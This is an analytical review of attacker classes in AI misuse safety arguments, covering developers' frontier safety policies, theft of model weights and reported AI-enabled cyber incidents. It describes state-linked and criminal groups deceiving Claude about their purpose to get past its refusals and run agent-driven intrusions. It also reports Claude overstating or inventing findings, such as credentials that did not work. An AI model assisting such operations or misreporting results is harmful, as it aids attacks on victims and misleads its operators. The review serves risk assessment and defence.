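# State and non-state attackers in AI-enabled cyber and biological misuse

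## What is an attacker profile, and why does a safety argument need one?

In November 2025 an AI developer reported an espionage operation in which its models did 80 to 90% of the work of breaking in, and people intervened only for critical decisions. Planning for biological misuse has centred on a very different attacker, someone who could not make a weapon without help. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both developments.

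Nobody can judge a claim that an AI system is safe against misuse without knowing which attacker the claim is about. An attacker profile is a short description of a possible misuser's skill, resources, motive and patience. Developers and researchers group similar profiles into attacker classes, such as novices or criminal groups, and treat everyone in a class alike.

### Misuse safety arguments and exclusions

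*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of use. A misuse safety argument is the version in which a developer argues that people who misuse the system will not cause more than a stated level of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two ways to make this argument. The developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability or, once the model has it, must show that the safeguards hold.

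*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety argument for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that the expected large-scale harm added by the assistant, with its safeguards on, does not exceed some threshold. Three claims support it: the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway; the safeguards keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold; and the safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

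The developer's evidence also depends on the attacker being a novice. The developer hires a red team to try to get round the safeguards, and argues that its members are on average more competent than a novice and at least as well equipped. It dismisses the possibility that someone has secretly corrupted the model's training data, because nobody able to do so would want to help novices make pathogens. It also assumes that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to strip out the safeguards. These arguments are reasonable if the attacker is a lone amateur, but the developer would need new evidence for each of them if the attacker were a national intelligence service.

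Patience matters even more, because Clymer and colleagues model a safeguard as a delay. If someone would reach a given chance of success after three months with an unguarded assistant, reaching the same chance with safeguards takes three months plus the time needed to get past the filters and replace banned accounts. The risk falls because some people give up first, so the model includes a distribution of how long novices will keep trying. A government programme with salaried staff and years of funding does not belong in that distribution, and a delay that defeats most amateurs may barely hinder it.

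An exclusion is a statement that the safety argument does not cover a given class of attacker. Similarly, a maker rates a front-door lock against a burglar with hand tools and a few minutes to spare, and the lock is not considered defective just because an army could get past it. Unlike a lock, however, an AI system may help the attackers its developer has excluded. Any resulting harm is part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, including the risk from excluded attackers.

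"We do not claim to stop states" is a much weaker statement than "states gain nothing important from this system", but a reader can easily confuse the two. Clymer and colleagues need the stronger statement because their top claim covers all the risk in the category, not only the risk from novices. They support it only with expert assessment of capability test results. That is thin evidence for setting aside every attacker above novice level, although they aimed to show the form of an argument, not to defend a real system. A developer who can only make the weaker statement has to narrow the top claim to match.

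Developers' published policies differ in whether they cover state attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an older Anthropic policy under which the company's ASL-3 standards, a set of stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, protect against misuse and model theft by "non-state adversaries". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers both state and non-state actors in its threat scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers name the threat actors they considered when they state what their safeguards must achieve. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls for specifying attackers' capability levels, from novices up to the persistent and well-organised groups that usually work for governments. A profile can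 also go out of date. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists unknown or changing attacker capabilities among the ways an argument about cyber misuse can fail.

### The attacker classes

A label such as "moderately capable" can hide differences in what attackers need from an AI system. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compares two invented attackers whom a hurried analyst might both describe that way. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who has worked alone for months in a shared university laboratory with less than $1,000 to spend. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure and at least $50,000, which wants its money within a week. The student already has the knowledge, so an AI system would mostly help with planning. The criminals know little about their target, and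 an AI system could supply that knowledge. A test of how well a model teaches beginners would therefore be useful for assessing the risk from the criminals but would reveal very little about the risk from the student.

Zhang's taxonomy has six attributes but omits motive. A profile used to estimate harm still has to include motive, because motive largely determines how often anyone attempts an attack.

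Six classes are enough for most purposes:

- Novices have at most a basic technical background and no specialist training in the domain concerned.
- Skilled individuals have the training but work alone or nearly so, like Zhang's microbiologist.
- Criminal groups are after money. They tend to repeat whatever pays, and they have little reason to spend years on one target.
- Terrorist groups want to do harm for a political or religious cause. Their means vary enormously. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost under $50,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent.
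- State-linked operators are groups that a government runs, sponsors or directs, or that whoever reports the case assesses to be in that position. A scientist does not become state-linked merely because a government funds the laboratory.
- State weapons programmes are a government's own efforts to develop weapons, with permanent staff, their own facilities and time to recover from failure.

The boundaries between types of attacker are blurred. A criminal crew that breaks into a network on a government's orders counts as state-linked for that job, regardless of its other activities. Work on hacking often uses a finer scale from the research organisation RAND, which sorts operations into five tiers, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. Zhang summarises a second-tier attacker as one proficient person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and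 personal equipment.

### How much harm a class adds

Profiles become useful when an analyst can turn them into an estimate. The usual starting point is this formula, calculated separately for each class:

Added expected harm = attempts per year × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without it) × harm per success

Attempts per year is the number of serious attempts by attackers in the class, which depends on how many attackers there are and how much they want the result. The difference between the chances of success with and without the AI system is what the system contributes to each attempt. Harm per success is the average damage from a successful attempt, in whatever unit the argument uses, such as deaths or dollars.

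Uplift is the wider term for how much using the AI system increases an attacker's speed, scale or chance of success. The bracket in the formula captures the chance of success directly, but it captures speed only where faster work lets more attackers finish before they run out of time or patience.

The subtraction limits the estimate to what AI changes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A criminal who would have broken in anyway adds nothing to the formula's result by using a chatbot, unless the chatbot also leads to more attempts or worse damage.

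An attack usually has several steps that all have to work, so analysts calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. If there are four steps and each has an even chance, the attack succeeds one time in sixteen. Help that makes one step certain doubles that chance to one in eight. But an attacker who cannot do one of the steps still has no chance of success, however much help they get with the other three. Uplift therefore depends on whether the AI system helps with the step that was holding the attacker back, and this differs between classes of attacker.

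The short formula also leaves something out. It holds the number of attempts and the harm per success fixed, and Clymer and colleagues list a fixed number of attempts among assumptions of which, they say, some are false, though a careful analyst can set them on the cautious side. Anterola and colleagues give a general form in which AI can change all three factors. Write N for attempts, P for the chance of success and h for harm per success, with 0 for the world without AI and 1 for the world with it. The total change then splits into three parts:

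N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀ = N₀(P₁ − P₀)h₀ + (N₁ − N₀)P₁h₀ + N₁P₁(h₁ − h₀)

The first term on the right is the short formula. The second is the harm from attempts that nobody would have made without AI, and the third is the harm from reaching bigger or more valuable targets. An analyst can ignore the last two only if there is some reason to think that AI neither draws in new attackers nor changes what they target.

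That reason is hard to find for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks and splits the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk from AI. AI raised both the number and the quality of attacks, so the short formula would probably miss part of the added harm from hacking.

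### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI misuse often conflate four questions: who uses AI most, who is seen using it, who gains most from it, and who adds most to expected harm. The formula fully covers only the last. Who gains most depends mainly on the bracketed term. Heavy use need not raise anyone's chance of success, and which users are seen depends on who is observing them.

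In an imaginary year of hacking, curious novices use AI most, because thousands of them ask chatbots for attack code every day, though they mostly get nowhere. The best-known attacker is a state-linked group that investigators at an AI company traced and described in a published report. The attacker who gains most per attempt is a skilled individual who could do every step except write the malicious program. A model now writes it, which raises that person's chance of success from almost none to a good one. Criminal groups add most to expected harm. They gain only a little from AI each time, but they attack hospitals and companies week after week, and a successful attack does great damage. With different numbers, the state-linked group could add most to expected harm instead, if it had attacked a power grid.

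The public record mostly shows which attackers have been seen. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence about attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, the research that companies and governments do on known hackers. Developers can't monitor attackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own machines. In biology and chemistry, governments often classify the data on what states do with AI. These gaps produce a selection effect, a distortion caused by some attackers being more likely than others to be looked for, detected, attributed or reported.

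Evidence on which attackers gain most from AI is weaker than it looks, even for hacking. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which AI helped weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. They call their results illustrative, which is fair because the nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked its figures for implausible values. Where they could compare the two sources, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The estimates also date from late 2025, and AI systems have become considerably better at hacking since then.

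Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers and assume that AI raises the chance of success for the three lower tiers but only the number of attempts for the two highest. They describe their values as illustrative guesses awaiting better data, so the model is not evidence that strong attackers gain less from AI. They gave no number for biological weapons because they judged the available evidence too thin to support one.

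## Which attackers do developers plan for in each domain?

Many large AI developers publish a frontier safety policy, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a developer may promise to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if it can give a certain kind of help with a biological weapon. Zhang examined the policies that twelve developers had in force on 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker from the parts on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

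The survey is a master's project, but it quotes the policies word for word and gives page numbers, so its entries are easy to check. Two entries need additions because Anthropic has since rewritten one of its thresholds and OpenAI has published a second framework alongside the one Zhang used. The other entries describe the policies as they stood in April.

| Developer | Attackers in chemical and biological misuse | Attackers in cyber misuse |
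|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience | A "determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
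| Magic | Non-experts and experts | Experts; a talented computer science undergraduate |
| Meta | Everyone from small, low-skilled cells to skilled groups with extensive resources | None directly; the yardstick is what a team of human experts could do in a month or more |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific education; experts with PhDs | Everyone from low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts |
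| OpenAI | Novices, experts, terrorists and non-state actors | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

In biology, developers mostly start from a person without specialist training. Anthropic and OpenAI consider stronger attackers only at a higher threshold, which mainly concerns weapons nobody has made before. For hacking, developers share no standard attacker. Magic assumes an undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, more than thirty times the budget that Clymer and colleagues allowed the novice in their example.

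States appear by name in only one entry, Google DeepMind's on cyber misuse, and that entry is hard to interpret. Zhang's extract is only the phrase "well-resourced state actors". The phrase comes from the same page as the company's reasoning about model theft, so Google DeepMind may have been discussing who could steal a model or gain from a stolen one, rather than whose hacking its safeguards should stop. The table can also understate what a developer considers. Meta's framework includes states in its threat scenarios, for example, but Zhang's extracts from it don't mention them.

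Zhang's main complaint is that many of the descriptions are too vague to test against. Few developers explain what makes an attacker "well-resourced", or where low skill ends and medium skill begins. These definitions affect how a developer should run its tests. If a tester counts a model as capable when it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, the test represents an attacker with the time and money to try a hundred times. The developer would need a different test for an attacker who would give up after five tries.

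### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes these attackers as individuals or small groups with limited resources.

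CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a much stronger attacker, such as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic assumes that the main barrier to developing such weapons is a shortage of human experts. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to get from designing an agent to releasing it. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets the team do without that specialist and the weapon could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

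This definition dates from version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, and version 3.4, from July, lists no further change to it. The April version that Zhang quotes referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that the revision better tracks the threat of concern. ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic regards the revision as a clarification, not a substantive change.

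The change looks like more than a clarification. The team is now described as well-resourced rather than moderately resourced, and the model has to replace a leading specialist, which is harder than giving a team useful help. But damage on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough, whereas in February's Risk Report Anthropic was concerned with damage "far beyond" that.

Anthropic's threshold also no longer mentions governments. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current text refers only to a team, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that it means the sorts of team that would be realistic for real attackers. Either a government or a wealthy private group could run such a team.

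The new definition fits a country that has money and competent scientists but no world-leading specialists well. A weapons programme that already employs such specialists doesn't need a model to replace them, so a model that only made them faster would not obviously reach CB-2.

Anthropic's policy does mention states in its threshold for automated research, which covers AI systems that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For such systems, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic currently tests for this threshold only in AI research.

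Anthropic also separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. For CB-2, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development. Its commitment therefore covers a narrower range of attackers than its recommendation does.

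The policy has no equivalent threshold for hacking. Besides the two weapons categories, February's Risk Report covers automated research and sabotage by AI models. Anthropic says it also considers other risks important and addresses them through its usage policy and other safety work. The "none" in Zhang's cyber column therefore reflects the scope of one document, and Anthropic may well plan for particular hackers elsewhere.

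### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

The High level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not describe an attacker. As quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. The "professional hackers" in Zhang's survey come from a different part of the framework.

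OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, does identify an attacker. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document has three tiers for hacking and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tier 2 for biology and chemistry repeats the High definition, while tier 2 for hacking adds that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". That phrase suggests a criminal group more than an intelligence agency, although a small government unit could benefit from the same automation.

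The attacker's skill matters much less at Critical, the top level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises Critical in cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Anyone who can give such a model a goal could use it, whether a teenager or an intelligence service, so what matters is who has access.

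A model can reach Tier 3 for biology and chemistry with or without a human attacker. It does so if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

Neither company's biological thresholds directly cover a trained scientist who wants to make a known agent. CB-1 and High cover people with basic training and known weapons, while CB-2 and the part of OpenAI's top tier about helping people cover new weapons. OpenAI places minor help for experts in its lowest tier and has no tier for giving them major help with a known threat. A model that could coach a beginner through the work would already have crossed CB-1 or High, so the gap matters for a model that can speed up an expert but cannot teach a beginner.

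OpenAI may soon change these levels. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that OpenAI was still using the High and Critical labels, and the company's safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November include no revised framework.

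OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe. The guidelines deal largely with what a model might do during training, rather than who might misuse it afterwards.

### Protecting a model against theft

An attacker can misuse a model through the developer's own products, where filters and account bans can hinder them, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it privately without filters. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats weight security and safeguards on use as separate parts of a policy. A developer can plan for different attackers in each part, and may leave states out of one but not the other.

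Discussions of theft often use RAND's five tiers of operational capacity, usually shortened to OC1 to OC5. RAND takes account of the number of people in an operation, their knowledge, infrastructure and money, and how long they can keep going. As Zhang summarises them, the tiers are:

- OC1: amateur attempts.
- OC2: opportunistic efforts by professionals.
- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
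- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

The tiers classify operations, so one intelligence agency could mount a routine operation at OC4 and a top-priority one at OC5. RAND also has a matching scale of security levels, where SL4 is security that would probably stop most OC4 operations. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4. It adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of safety rules. Those attackers would include some states, though Anthropic does not say which.

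Google DeepMind uses the RAND tiers to argue that biological misuse calls for less protection against theft of model weights. The company expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It considers those actors unlikely to pose a substantial OC3-level theft threat. If both claims are right, protecting the weights against criminal syndicates and intelligence agencies would do little to stop the actors who gain most.

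The argument depends on whoever steals a model also being the one who uses it. An OC4 group could steal a model and then sell it, leak it or lose control of it, and a novice could end up with an unguarded copy without stealing anything. The argument also depends on who gains most from a model, but a state weapons programme might gain less than a novice and still do more damage.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the changelog in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the weapons threat behind the standard involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak,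 a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. The few employees capable of stealing the model would therefore not change the risk much.

Both companies were thinking of many weak attackers, any of whom might succeed, rather than one strong attacker. That fits CB-1 better than CB-2, for which a single well-resourced team would be enough. Anthropic accordingly recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for CB-1 and protection against even well-resourced and well-staffed thieves for CB-2.

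European rules leave much of the choice to the developer. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, each developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. As published in July 2025, the code requires the goal to cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It doesn't list states separately, so a developer has to include them only if it expects them to attack.

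OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the company's public summary under the code. Its security section begins with OpenAI's controls, such as encrypting the weights and requiring several people to approve access to them. OpenAI groups these controls under network, device and personnel risks, so readers can learn little from the grouping about whether the company expects to face a criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

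### Stated exclusions and silence

Anthropic's decision on insiders is the clearest exclusion in these policies, because the company said which attackers it was leaving out and why. Google DeepMind is slightly less direct. It explains why the most likely biological attackers are bad at stealing, but leaves the reader to infer that more capable thieves matter less to that part of its plan.

Most of the biological thresholds do not exclude states. Amazon's and OpenAI's describe a person with little training, but a threshold only determines when a developer must act. Once a model crosses it, the resulting filters apply to everyone who uses the product, including government scientists. States do fall outside the plan when a model would help a state programme but not a novice, because a threshold written around novices will not trigger new safeguards in that case.

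Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) describe no attackers, so readers cannot tell whether they considered states and decided not to mention them, or never considered them. Major developers of freely downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published descriptions of attackers either. Zhang considers this omission more serious, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights and so has to think about possible attackers before release.

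## Who has been seen using AI in cyber operations?

Most public evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies whose products they used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look at what users ask the model to do, ban attackers and publish reports on what they did. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check its reports.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

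The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified some of the affected organisations.

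GTG-1002 built software that split an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The copies worked as agents, meaning they could run programs and act on the results instead of only giving advice. The software also tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied to it about who they were and what the work was for.

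People chose the targets, and Claude examined several targets' systems at once for weaknesses. When it found one, it prepared an exploit, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out what each one gave access to, and moved on to further machines, while people approved access to the most sensitive systems. It sorted the data it found by intelligence value, and a person approved what to take. Claude kept written records throughout so one operator could take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that GTG-1002 later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

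Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work over the whole campaign. In one example it gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours working on a victim's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

The group mostly used standard security-testing tools, and the code it wrote itself mainly connected them to Claude. Anthropic inferred that less experienced and less wealthy groups could soon carry out similar attacks. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully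 autonomous attacks.

### How strong is the evidence?

Outside security researchers questioned Anthropic's account when it appeared. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records, and gave no grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. It may have had good grounds, since investigators often withhold evidence that would reveal how they caught someone, but readers cannot verify the attribution. The company later used weaker wording, calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored" in September 2026.

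Anthropic based the 80 to 90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. That is too fast for a person to type, so software must have sent them. But speed alone doesn't show who was making the decisions, because an ordinary script without AI can work at that rate too. The text of the requests would be much better evidence, and Anthropic could presumably read it, but it published none of them.

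Anthropic estimates that the human operators did 10 to 20% of the "total effort", but it could see only the work that passed through Claude. People also had to build the attack software, choose the targets, check Claude's claims and run any follow-up spying, and they could have done much of this elsewhere. Their share of the whole campaign was therefore probably larger than Anthropic's estimate.

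None of this undermines the claim that Claude did most of the work between human decisions. In Anthropic's two examples, people worked for minutes while Claude worked for hours. The exact percentage and the attribution are less certain.

Other companies reported less dramatic uses of AI around the same time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers who used AI to speed up old methods but did not gain new offensive capabilities from OpenAI's models. This is consistent with Anthropic's findings, since a group that relied on Claude would not appear in ChatGPT's records, and GTG-1002 also gained mainly speed and scale.

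According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), Microsoft considers Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the first models to show the potential to orchestrate complex attacks on their own. Both are newer than the models available to GTG-1002. If Microsoft is right, the autonomy of GTG-1002's campaign came from Claude and the group's own software together, and another attacker could not have got the same result just by asking Claude for it.

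### Other state-linked groups

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a second case of state-linked hacking in detail. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

GTG-20006 was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days taking the system apart to learn how it worked and who supplied the components. In a separate operation, the group broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

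GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though people still chose each target. Its AI agents also monitored whether security products recognised the group's malicious programs, and rebuilt the ones that had stopped working. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, because someone then has to write new ones. Anthropic argues that automatic rebuilding shifts much of that work back onto defenders.

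Anthropic gave better evidence for this attribution than it did for GTG-1002. It said that one operator spoke Russian and that the targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage. It also said its findings were consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic published technical traces that other investigators can check, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July 2026.

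Google has reported on more state-linked groups than Anthropic, though mostly in less detail. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity from late 2025. An Iranian group, APT42, gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to respond to. A North Korean group, UNC2970, researched jobs and salaries at defence companies so that it could pose as a recruiter. Chinese groups asked for help with programming and analysing software flaws, and one of them used Gemini several days a week. Google concluded that government-backed groups were becoming more productive but had not yet made breakthroughs that changed the overall threat.

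Three months later, Google reported more automated uses. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code worked. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents kept an updated record of the targets' systems and chose which tool to use next. This resembles how GTG-1002 worked, though Google does not report that either target was broken into.

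The 2026 Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. According to Help Net Security's summary of the report, some Chinese state groups used AI to find software flaws or get tips on exploiting them, while Russian attackers used it to write tools and to increase the speed and scale of their operations. North Koreans used AI to create false identities for remote IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under invented names. Many of these workers are there to earn money for the North Korean state, so a state-linked scheme can have the same motive as ordinary crime.

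OpenAI has also caught state-linked hackers using ChatGPT. In October 2025, it described accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and appeared to be serving Chinese intelligence needs (OpenAI, 2025). They used ChatGPT for writing scripts and for phishing (sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or install malicious programs).

OpenAI's 2026 reports have focused on misuse other than cyber operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, mostly covers scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two Chinese propaganda networks. The October report was also about propaganda, from Russia and Iran, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. State hackers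 may have used ChatGPT less in 2026, or OpenAI may have chosen to write about other misuse.

### Criminals and a lone activist

Criminals were using AI in break-ins before GTG-1002 became public. Anthropic's August 2025 report covered extortion and ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a case Anthropic called "vibe hacking", people still directed the attacks closely. Anthropic considered GTG-1002 an escalation because people intervened much less often even though the operation was larger.

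OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) described accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Their users wanted help developing programs that steal passwords or control other people's computers. A person would still have had to use the programs to carry out an attack.

By 2026, some criminals had delegated most of an attack to AI. Anthropic disrupted several groups that it suspects are affiliated with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to leak it. In one case, AI agents did nearly all of the work. The attackers broke into an online software provider and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login data covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

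The suspected affiliates' other victims included a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, the attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In one attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operator often seemed not to understand the victim's systems in detail and let the AI find the valuable data.

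Another criminal, a Russian speaker known as GTG-50020, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. In 2026 this criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating an approach that had worked once. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it knew of in which attackers had probably used AI to help develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, a task more often associated with advanced state groups. The attackers were prominent criminal groups planning to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google found it and worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, but the style and content of the code gave it high confidence that they had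 used some AI model.

In February, Google wrote that financially motivated attackers had not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tools. The May case shows how quickly a general statement about criminals' abilities can go out of date. It doesn't show that criminals had overtaken states, since a state group with a similar exploit would probably keep it secret and use it sparingly.

The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion came in early July 2026, according to Help Net Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft cites a July campaign called JadePuffer, probably the same case, as an example of the move towards fully autonomous attacks.

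One of Anthropic's cases involves a single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, rather than a state or criminal group. In spring 2026 the activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist tracked 42 targets and got into the internal systems of at least 14. One political campaign platform alone lost about 140,000 records, including some that contained people's political opinions.

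The activist then combined the stolen material with data that others had leaked and built a search service on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name. Anthropic says one person created the whole platform. Before AI agents, this would usually have required several people with different skills.

### Has the method spread to every kind of attacker?

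Anthropic says the operating model it documented in GTG-1002 has spread to every class of actor it investigated. In this model, AI agents do the detailed work while people choose targets and review results. Attackers no longer have to build the software around the agents, because anyone can download programs that do much of the same job. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used such programs.

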